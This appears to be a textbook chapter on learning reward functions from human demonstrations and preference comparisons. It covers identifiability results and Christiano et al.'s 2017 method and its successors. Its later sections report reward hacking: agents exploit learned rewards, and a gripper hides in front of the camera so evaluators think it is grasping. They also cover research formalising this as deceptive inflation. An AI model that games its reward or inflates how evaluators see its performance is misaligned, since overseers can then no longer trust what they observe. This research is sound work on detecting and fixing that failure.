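So far we have assumed a correct model of how reward leads to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without knowing that link. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

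Take a chess player who keeps losing. She may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well, or have no preference and move out of habit. All three accounts fit every move. For any policy whatsoever, the observer can construct similar explanations:

- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the lowest immediate reward.
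- The reward is always zero, and the planner produces $\pi$ regardless.

Unlike the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues studied, this one can remain even when the observer watches the person in more environments, because the same constructions work there too.

Choosing the simplest explanation is unlikely to recover the right reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward. Any pair that fits can generate $\pi$, so it can't be much simpler than $\pi$. Each of the three odd explanations is just $\pi$ plus a few lines of code, which makes it about as simple as an explanation can be. A reasonable explanation also has to specify which moves were mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the explanation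 that a player wants to lose is almost as simple as the explanation that the player wants to win.

Part of the argument is informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable account takes a single symbol. The result also applies only to an observer with no other evidence. People routinely judge one another's mistakes and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour alone. The maximum-entropy model is one such assumption, under which people make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little. If every method needs such an assumption, it matters a great deal how wrong the assumption can be before the inferred reward becomes useless.

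### Small errors in the model of the person

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model of the demonstrator's behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose the reward for knocking over a vase is 13.8 lower than the reward for moving past it. Under the maximum-entropy model, a demonstrator would knock it over about once in a million attempts, but her hand actually slips once in a thousand. The KL divergence between the two distributions is only 0.006. Yet from one collision per thousand attempts, the algorithm infers a reward difference of $\log 999\approx6.9$, half the true figure.

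Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic one concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a joystick. For any set of demonstrations and any permitted error in the human model, however small, they constructed a demonstrator who stays within that error but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The recorded actions are even the ones this demonstrator is most likely to take. The construction changes the demonstrator's action probabilities only at the exact angles recorded. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan acknowledge that real people are unlikely to favour 31.4 degrees while avoiding 31.5.

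For better-behaved people, they proved a bound on the expected error in the reward's parameters $\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, both under the true reward. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The condition is that the log-probability of each action, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises must not become attractive again later. In experiments on small grids and the video game Lunar Lander, with simulated biases and with real human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

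The two papers are compatible because the bound depends heavily on $c$. In the vase example, $c$ is at most about one in a million, so the bound permits a squared error of more than 10,000. Inference is therefore least reliable for actions that people almost never take, including the disasters a designer most wants the reward to rule out. Hong and colleagues also assume that enough correct data would identify the reward uniquely, which excludes all the ambiguity described earlier.

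Consistent biases can harm reward inference more than random errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) considers a person who plans at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is beyond that range. An algorithm that assumes the person plans far ahead but makes random errors infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good. In the paper's simulations, this wrong assumption hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did when the algorithm accounted for it.

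### Adding evidence about the person

One reply is to learn people's biases from data along with the reward. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn general biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest the same. Narrower assumptions have worked better. Reddy and colleagues (2018) assumed that people act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about how a machine moves, and learning those beliefs made the inferred reward more accurate.

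A demonstrator may also be bad at the task only because she is still learning it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) analyses an observer who sees such a learner's actions but not her rewards. If the observer knows only that her average loss per step shrinks to zero, he can keep up with her by predicting that her latest action is the best one. In a task with a single state, his total loss exceeds hers by at most 1. But he can't learn how she values the alternatives, because someone who always picks the first option might like only that one or like them all equally.

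The observer can learn more if the demonstrator's choices gradually approach the Boltzmann form, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. He can then estimate each option's reward, up to a constant, from the logarithm of how often she has chosen it. With a known rationality parameter of 1, frequencies of 70%, 20% and 10% give values of 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88, centred on zero. The effect of her early mistakes fades, and his average error shrinks towards zero if she learns fast enough and keeps trying every option. These results are theorems, not findings from experiments on people, and the error bounds are worse for rarely chosen actions, as in the vase example.

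Language can supply information that behaviour lacks. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A curved path might mean that the demonstrator wants to protect the laptop, keep near the person or simply move in curves. The researchers gave the instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", to a language model, which marked each of the 19 numbers describing the scene as relevant ($m_j=1$) or irrelevant ($m_j=0$). They then added a penalty to the maximum-entropy objective:

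$$\lambda\sum_{s}\;\sum_{j\,:\,m_j=0}\big|R_\theta(\tilde s_j,\ell)-R_\theta(s,\ell)\big|,$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction and $\tilde s_j$ is the state with random noise added to its $j$-th number. The reward model thus loses points if an irrelevant detail changes its output.

In simulation, a reward model that received the instruction without this penalty needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the team used each learned reward to choose the best of several recorded paths. The penalty reduced the loss in true reward by 44.8% with the language model's markings and by 59.4% with perfect ones. Deleting the details marked irrelevant worked poorly with the language model's markings, because a wrong deletion can't be undone.

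Instructions can be ambiguous too. For commands like "Stay away", Hwang and colleagues had a language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path and guess what the person meant. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. The method still assumes that demonstrators are noisily rational, so it narrows down what they might care about but does not correct for systematic mistakes in how they pursue it.

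## Learning a reward from comparisons of video clips, 2017

Learning from demonstrations requires someone who can do the task. Hardly anyone could steer the simulated one-legged robot Hopper through a backflip, and it is also hard to write a formula that scores how good a backflip is. But almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which looks more like a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such judgments to train a neural network as the reward function, while training agents to maximize that reward.

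Researchers had already used judgments in place of demonstrations on smaller problems. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a person give positive or negative feedback on an agent's moves in Tetris. The agent learned to predict the feedback and chose the move it expected the person to like most. It cleared about 66 lines in its third game, when most of the rival programs still played randomly, although some of those cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so their scores for the same play change over time.

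In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag asked an expert to rank each new robot behaviour against earlier ones, and fitted a linear score to the rankings. They had swarms of small robots in mind. The follow-up, *APRIL* (2012), explains that an expert can't demonstrate what one robot in a swarm should do because the goal concerns the swarm as a whole. Christiano and colleagues kept the comparisons but replaced whole runs with short clips and the linear score with a deep network.

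### Three processes in parallel

The method consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program selects pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

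Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. In early experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that shorter clips saved people hardly any time. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame.

People saw only a tiny part of the training. An Atari agent practised for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 steps per second, while the 5,500 pairs of clips that people compared added up to about five hours of video. At 2017 prices, the computing for one game cost about $25, and 5,000 labels would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

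### From choices to rewards

To learn from a choice, the algorithm needs a formula for how likely a person is to make it. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sums of the predicted rewards $R_\theta$ over the steps of clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives the probability that the person prefers the first clip as

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp S_1}{\exp S_1+\exp S_2}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(S_2-S_1)}.$$

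In the same way, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A difference of 1 in summed reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

The reward model's weights $\theta$ minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the answers that people gave:

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=-\sum_{i}\Big(y_i\log\hat P_i+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\hat P_i\big)\Big).$$

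Here $\hat P_i$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip of pair $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if she chose that clip, 0 if she chose the other and 0.5 for a tie. The algorithm discards "can't tell" answers. Researchers later used the same loss on pairs of texts to train language models, and were still using it for simulated robots in 2026.

Suppose the rewards sum to 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second. The predicted probability that the person will prefer the first clip is then $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.73$. The loss is $-\log 0.73=0.31$ if she prefers the first clip and $-\log 0.27=1.31$ if she prefers the second. Training raises the rewards in the clip she chose and lowers those in the other. The gradient of the loss with respect to each clip's summed reward has magnitude 0.27 if she made the expected choice and 0.73 if she made the unexpected one.

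Under the formula, a mistake on an obvious pair is almost impossible, but people sometimes press the wrong key no matter how obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability to $0.9\hat P+0.05$.

| Summed rewards | Person prefers | Loss | Loss with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | First clip | 0.31 | 0.35 |
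| 3 and 2 | Second clip | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 and 0 | First clip | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 10 and 0 | Second clip | 10.00 | 2.99 |

With the allowance, a single slip on an obvious pair costs about 3 instead of 10 and barely changes the weights.

Each answer applies to a whole clip, so the network has to learn which frames led to it. Kinds of frames that keep appearing in preferred clips end up with high rewards. Summing the rewards over a clip without discounting assumes that the person doesn't care when in the clip something happens.

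Because all the clips in a task were equally long, the comparisons could not determine the constant added to the reward at each step, which had led GAIL's agents to prolong episodes. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making all episodes the same length. A robot that fell over received a penalty and carried on, and the Atari agents got no signal when a life or a game ended. Their stated reason was that ending an episode at a fall already tells the agent something about the task. With episodes of equal length, they could shift the predicted rewards to an average of zero without changing which behaviour was best.

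### Choosing clips by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the answers, and used the models' normalised average as the reward. Because some comparisons are more informative than others, the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed the person those on which the three models' predictions varied most.

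Disagreement among the models is different from a prediction near 50%. If the models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the person will prefer the first clip, at least two of them are wrong, and the person's answer will help to correct them. If all three give 0.5, the clips may be equally good, and the program skips the pair.

The program requested comparisons most often at the start of training and less often later. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, so that the agent had some reward to follow from the beginning.

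### Robots and Atari games

The team tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true reward from the agents, blacking out the score on the game screen, and used it to measure performance. Some agents learned from people's choices between clips, and others from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

With 700 labels, which take a person less than an hour, the robots did nearly as well in all eight tasks as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels from the program, they did slightly better than those agents. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped, because it rewards behaviour that usually comes just before success. They also mention more ordinary explanations, such as a change in the scale of the rewards.

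Human labels ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was the four-legged Ant, which learned considerably more from human labels. The labelers had instructions to prefer clips in which the Ant stood upright, which turned out to be good guidance. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less helpful.

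The Atari games were harder. With only 3,300 labels from the program, the agents matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they came close but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never matched it.

In most games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of labels from a program, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer program labels. Christiano and colleagues list human error, disagreement between contractors and uneven labelling speed as possible causes of the shortfall. Lee, Smith and colleagues later tested the effect of errors alone in *B-Pref* (2021) by having a simulated teacher give the wrong answer 10% of the time. The agents often did poorly, including those trained with an updated version of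 Christiano's method.

On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, training on human labels worked better than training on the game's score. The score rewards overtaking, which an untrained agent rarely manages by chance. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could start learning before it had overtaken a car.

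These experiments are weaker evidence about people than about the algorithm. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, and one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks. The contractors also had fairly exact rules. For the Hopper, they had to choose the clip in which a particular joint moved further to the right, using its height to break ties. The benchmarks therefore tested whether people could apply a known rule well enough to train an agent, not whether the method could learn a goal that nobody had written down.

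### The backflip

The team then trained a simulated robot, the Hopper, to perform a behaviour that had no existing reward. One of the researchers compared about 900 pairs of clips of the robot in less than an hour, while it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a hand-written alternative that took two hours to write. In symbols, the reward is

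$$r=\omega\,(1+0.3h+0.1e+0.05b),$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is height, $e$ measures how hard the joints are working and $b$ is the speed of backward movement. The robot did flip, but OpenAI found the result "a lot less elegant". The formula has no term for a clean landing. A person comparing clips can take the landing into account without having to define it.

The method's developers judged this one behaviour themselves, so the saving of an hour shouldn't be taken too literally. But they got similar results with other behaviours. With 800 comparisons, the two-legged half-cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. An open-source reproduction, *learning from human preferences*, also used human comparisons to train an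 agent to drive level with other cars.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues then removed or changed one part of the method at a time, using labels from the program.

In the robot tasks, the agent would have needed many more comparisons to do equally well if they had been between single frames instead of clips. Replacing the comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip made the results in these tasks much worse, even though a total contains more information than a choice. The size of the rewards varies greatly there, which makes totals hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires the model to get the difference between two clips roughly right. On Atari, where the team had limited every reward to between −1 and 1, neither kind of label was consistently better.

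Choosing queries by disagreement gave mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation to choosing the most useful query. It can miss errors when the three networks, which are similar, agree on a wrong prediction.

Later tests have not settled how much it helps to choose clips by uncertainty. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing clips for a simulated four-legged robot. Choosing by disagreement between reward models or by a single model's uncertainty worked best, even though more of the chosen pairs were ties. Choosing clips to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible was no better than choosing at random. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a separate reward model for each of several teachers with conflicting aims. They found only a modest gain from choosing by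 uncertainty and use random pairs.

The change with the strangest result was to collect all the comparisons at the start of training.

### The endless rally in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. When the reward model stopped receiving new comparisons, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

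The comparisons were correct, because a program had computed them from the true score, but they came from the wrong period of training. An untrained agent misses most balls, so its clips presumably contain many lost points and few winning shots. A reward model could learn from them that losing a point is bad without learning that scoring one is good. An endless rally is a perfect strategy under that reward, because no point is lost while the rally continues.

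Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) describe a related problem in *Learning through human feedback*. As the agent explores, the reward model must predict rewards for situations on which nobody has given feedback. If the predictions are too high, the agent learns to seek out those situations. With continued feedback, a person would soon see clips of the endless rally next to clips of a winning shot, and her choices would correct the error. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to give feedback throughout training.

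The finished reward model may only work for the agent it was trained with. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward model and an agent together on the half-cheetah, froze the reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had run a smaller test of this kind in a study that added demonstrations.

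The new half-cheetah agents often did badly on the true reward. When the original agent had more practice between rounds of comparisons, it performed better but the new agents performed worse. McKinney and colleagues think this is because a skilled agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the awkward movements that a beginner has to get past.

In a small grid with two rooms, a single reward model sometimes gave spuriously high rewards in the room that the original agent rarely visited. Averaging five models lowered these rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original.

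Frozen rewards sometimes work. In Gleave and colleagues' point maze, new agents trained on a reward learned from comparisons did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports near-optimal results for new policies trained on its repaired rewards in traffic, blood-sugar and epidemic simulations. In the blood-sugar task, though, performance fell when the new policy trained for much longer than the original had.

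### The gripper that seemed to grasp

Continued feedback does not help if the person misjudges what she sees. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object without grasping it. The evaluators chose the clips that looked like a grasp, so the reward model learned to reward that appearance. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error.

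Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of this kind of failure. The evaluator sees observations $\vec o$ instead of the true states $\vec s$, and forms a belief $B(\vec s\mid\vec o)$ about what happened. If each sequence of states always produces the same observations, the reward model learns the return that the evaluator expects under that belief:

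$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s'}B\big(\vec s'\mid\vec o(\vec s)\big)\,G(\vec s').$$

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0, and the evaluator is 90% sure of a grasp whenever she sees what looks like one. A robot that tries to grasp the object and succeeds half the time has a true value of 0.5, and the reward model gives it 0.45 if its failures are obvious. A robot that always holds its gripper in front of the object, so that it only appears to grasp it, has a true value of 0 but receives 0.9, so training will favour this behaviour.

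Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy makes the evaluator overestimate its performance more than the best policy would. They call it overjustification when a policy sacrifices real performance to make good work more visible. They prove that a policy that maximises the apparent return but not the true one must do at least one of the two. This can happen without any intention on the robot's part when the reward depends on appearances.

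The robot tasks had a milder version of the same limitation. Their original rewards included a penalty for large forces at the joints, which Christiano and colleagues removed because people can't see forces in a video and so can't express a preference about them.

OpenAI fixed the gripper problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. An algorithm could instead keep the video as it is and correct for the evaluator's belief. Lang and colleagues show that this correction can sometimes recover the true return up to a constant, if the algorithm knows what she believes. It would not work for the gripper if a real grasp and a fake one always looked the same. The algorithm could then learn only the mixture $0.9\,G(\text{grasp})+0.1\,G(\text{fake})$ from her choices, and many pairs of values give the same mixture.

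## Fewer labels, mixed evidence and better models of the person, from 2018

Christiano and colleagues collected up to 1,400 comparisons for a simulated robot and 5,500 for an Atari game. The reward model can't have learned much from many of the early answers, because an untrained agent moves at random and the person is comparing two clips of random movement. Later researchers tried to extract more information from each answer, and some of them questioned what an answer means.

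### Asking fewer questions

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) let the agent explore before asking anyone anything. For its first 10,000 steps, the agent receives a reward for novelty,

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\big\|s-s^{(k)}\big\|,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state among those it has already visited. States far from anything familiar earn more, so the first clips that a person sees show a range of different movements.

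PEBBLE also changed how the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, because the reward model keeps changing. PEBBLE's agent stores all its experience and learns from it repeatedly, so it needs much less practice, but the stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes. If the model once gave a wave of the leg 0.1 and now gives it 0.9, the agent's memory would still contain 0.1. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step after each change to the reward model. On a four-legged robot, this relabelling improved performance a lot, and the initial exploration improved it further.

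| Task | Comparisons | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Running or walking, three robots | 400–1,400 | Program |
| Closing a drawer, opening a window or door, pressing a button | 2,500–10,000 | Program |
| Sweeping an object into place, opening a drawer | 25,000–50,000 | Program |
| Hopper backflip | 50 | Researchers |
| Waving a front leg | 200 | Researchers |

With 1,400 comparisons, the running and walking robots did as well as robots trained on the true reward. An updated version of Christiano's method did worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. The backflip took 50 comparisons instead of about 900, although in both cases the researchers gave the answers and judged the result themselves. Opening a drawer still took 50,000 comparisons, which would take a person 42 to 69 hours at three to five seconds per answer.

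A program can easily give that many answers, and most later tests have also used simulated teachers. These teachers usually apply the true reward without mistakes, so learning from people would probably take more labels than the reported counts suggest.

### Adding demonstrations

On some games, comparisons alone achieve nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that explores at random hardly ever scores, so most pairs of clips contain nothing worth preferring. Ibarz and colleagues gave their agents between three and nine recorded games by an expert player, and used the recordings in three ways:

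- The agent imitates the expert before anyone compares clips, so its first clips already show sensible play.
- The recordings stay in the agent's memory throughout training, and an extra loss pushes the estimated value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin.
- In some runs, a program also pairs the agent's early clips with clips of the expert and marks the expert's as better, which adds 1,000 free labels to the first 500.

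Training then alternates between comparisons and practice, as in the 2017 method. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours. The scores below come from runs with simulated answers, and the runs that combined demonstrations and comparisons also used the free labels.

| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
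|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

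Demonstrations helped a lot in the hard-to-explore games Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. They lowered the score on Enduro, where the expert played fairly poorly. Comparisons improved on pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, where they seriously hurt performance unless the free labels were included. The agents still scored far below the expert in six of the nine games.

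Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it. This agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside the model, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. The new agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly. Such drops were only temporary when comparisons continued during training.

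### Learning from ranked failures

Imitating an expert tends to bring the agent towards the expert's level. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar limit because it looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, looked instead for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. If three poor drivers cover 10, 20 and 30 metres and are ranked by distance, a reward for distance fits the ranking and is higher still for a drive of 100 metres.

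T-REX starts from a ranked set of demonstrations, typically 12, which take at most 66 comparisons to rank. It cuts them into thousands of pairs of short clips and, in each pair, labels the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. Many of these labels are wrong, since a poor game can contain a good moment, but the large number of labels compensates for the errors. The reward model trains on these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, and an agent then trains on the learned reward with no further human feedback.

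On Atari, partly trained agents provided the demonstrations. The team ranked the demonstrations by true score in one experiment and by the majority vote of online workers in another.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Human rankings correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
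| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games when given the true ranking of the demonstrations, and in five when given a human ranking. But the demonstrations were very weak. Those that Ibarz and colleagues used scored 38 times as high on average. A high score also doesn't prove that the learned reward was right. On Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly for games better than the demonstrations, but the agent still scored highly because it found, by chance, a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge. On Pong, the reward model came to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner, much like the endless rally of 2017.

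The ranking does not have to come from a person. For simulated robots, Brown and colleagues ranked the recordings by when a learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better. With this ranking, the half-cheetah ran 51 metres, compared with 47 with the true ranking and 13 in the best demonstration.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put demonstrations, comparisons and other signals into one formula. Whatever the person does, she picks an option $C$ from a set $\mathcal D$, and she tends to pick options that lead to a high return:

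$$P(C\mid\mathcal D,R)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta R(\psi(C))\big)}{\sum_{C'\in\mathcal D}\exp\big(\beta R(\psi(C'))\big)}.$$

Here $\psi(C)$ is the trajectory that option $C$ stands for, and $\beta$ expresses how reliably she chooses. This is the Bradley-Terry model when $\mathcal D$ contains two clips, and the maximum-entropy model of a demonstrator when $\mathcal D$ contains every possible trajectory. Switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on. If carrying on is worth 3 less than stopping and $\beta=1$, she switches it off with probability 0.95.

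The formula makes it easy to combine evidence, because the probabilities of independent choices multiply. DemPref, the method of Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, had already done this for two kinds of feedback. It assumes a reward of the form $w^\top\Phi(\xi)$ with hand-picked features $\Phi$. All weight vectors of length at most 1 start out equally plausible, and then

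$$P(w\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\beta_D\sum_i w^\top\Phi(\xi_i)\Big)\prod_j P(\text{choice}_j\mid w),$$

where the $\xi_i$ are the demonstrations. These narrow the weights to a rough region, but not reliably to the right point. People steer robot arms clumsily, and they don't always want a machine to behave as they do: Palan and colleagues cite a finding that people want their self-driving cars to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves. Comparisons then do the fine adjustment. For each question, the algorithm looks for two new motions such that either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights. The person ranks them together with her favourite so far, which at the start is her own demonstration.

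Fifteen people used DemPref to teach a real seven-jointed arm to reach for a target, which took about 30 minutes of human time. They rated the resulting robot as more successful than one trained by inverse reinforcement learning, and preferred using DemPref. A linear reward with known features is much easier to estimate than a neural network, so the 30 minutes is little guide to how long learning from camera images would take.

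With a neural network, the sum over every possible trajectory becomes a problem. DemPref leaves that sum out of its first factor. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, replace it with a sum over trajectories that somebody has actually recorded. Their method, LEOPARD, ranks good demonstrations above everything the agent does, and failed demonstrations below it. Each recorded trajectory $\tau_i$ contributes the factor

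$$\frac{\exp(\beta R_\theta(\tau_i))}{\exp(\beta R_\theta(\tau_i))+\sum_{\tau_k\text{ ranked below }\tau_i}\exp(\beta R_\theta(\tau_k))}.$$

Suppose a good demonstration has a predicted return of 2, two runs by the agent have 1 and 0, and a failed demonstration has −1. With $\beta=1$, the good demonstration contributes a factor of 0.64 and the agent's runs contribute 0.88 and 0.73, which multiply to a likelihood of 0.41. Any ranked pair in the wrong order would make one factor, and therefore the likelihood, a half or less. So if the loss, the negative logarithm of the likelihood, is below $\log 2$, the predicted returns match every ranking in the training data.

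In simulations with limited feedback, LEOPARD clearly outperformed the usual method of fitting a reward to the demonstrations and then adjusting it with comparisons. Mixing feedback types often worked better than using a single type. One weakness of LEOPARD is that it assumes a good demonstration is better than anything the agent will ever do, which becomes false if the agent outperforms the demonstrator. T-REX avoids this assumption by comparing demonstrations only with one another.

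### Judging clips by regret

In some of their runs, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the program with human contractors, whose answers produced clearly worse agents on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. On Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Hits matter mainly because they make scoring possible, but the reward model rewarded them for their own sake. The agents therefore learned that it was sometimes worth missing the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

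Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that the summed-reward formula misdescribes people in general. They propose that people compare clips by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. Without discounting or randomness, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_n$ is

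$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=v^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}r_t+v^*(s_n)\Big),$$

where $v^*$ is the value of a state under the best policy. The probability of preferring the first clip is

$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^1)-\text{regret}(\sigma^2)\big)}.$$

Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal and receives a reward of −1 per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the older formula predicts an even split. The regret of the first is $-5-(-2-3)=0$ and that of the second is $-5-(-2-7)=4$, so the new formula predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first. In another of the paper's examples, a car about to hit a wall at speed has not yet lost any reward, while a car that has just escaped with a scrape has lost some, so the older formula favours the car about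 to crash.

When outcomes are random, the definition changes to the sum of $v^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)$, where $Q^*$ is the expected return from taking an action and then acting optimally. Under this definition, buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

To test this on people, the team taught 50 online workers a delivery game on a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each cell of road cost one or two. The workers gave 1,812 preferences between short clips. On answers held back from fitting, the average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. This means that the three methods typically gave the person's answer a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret is the better model, but people's answers are hard to predict with either one.

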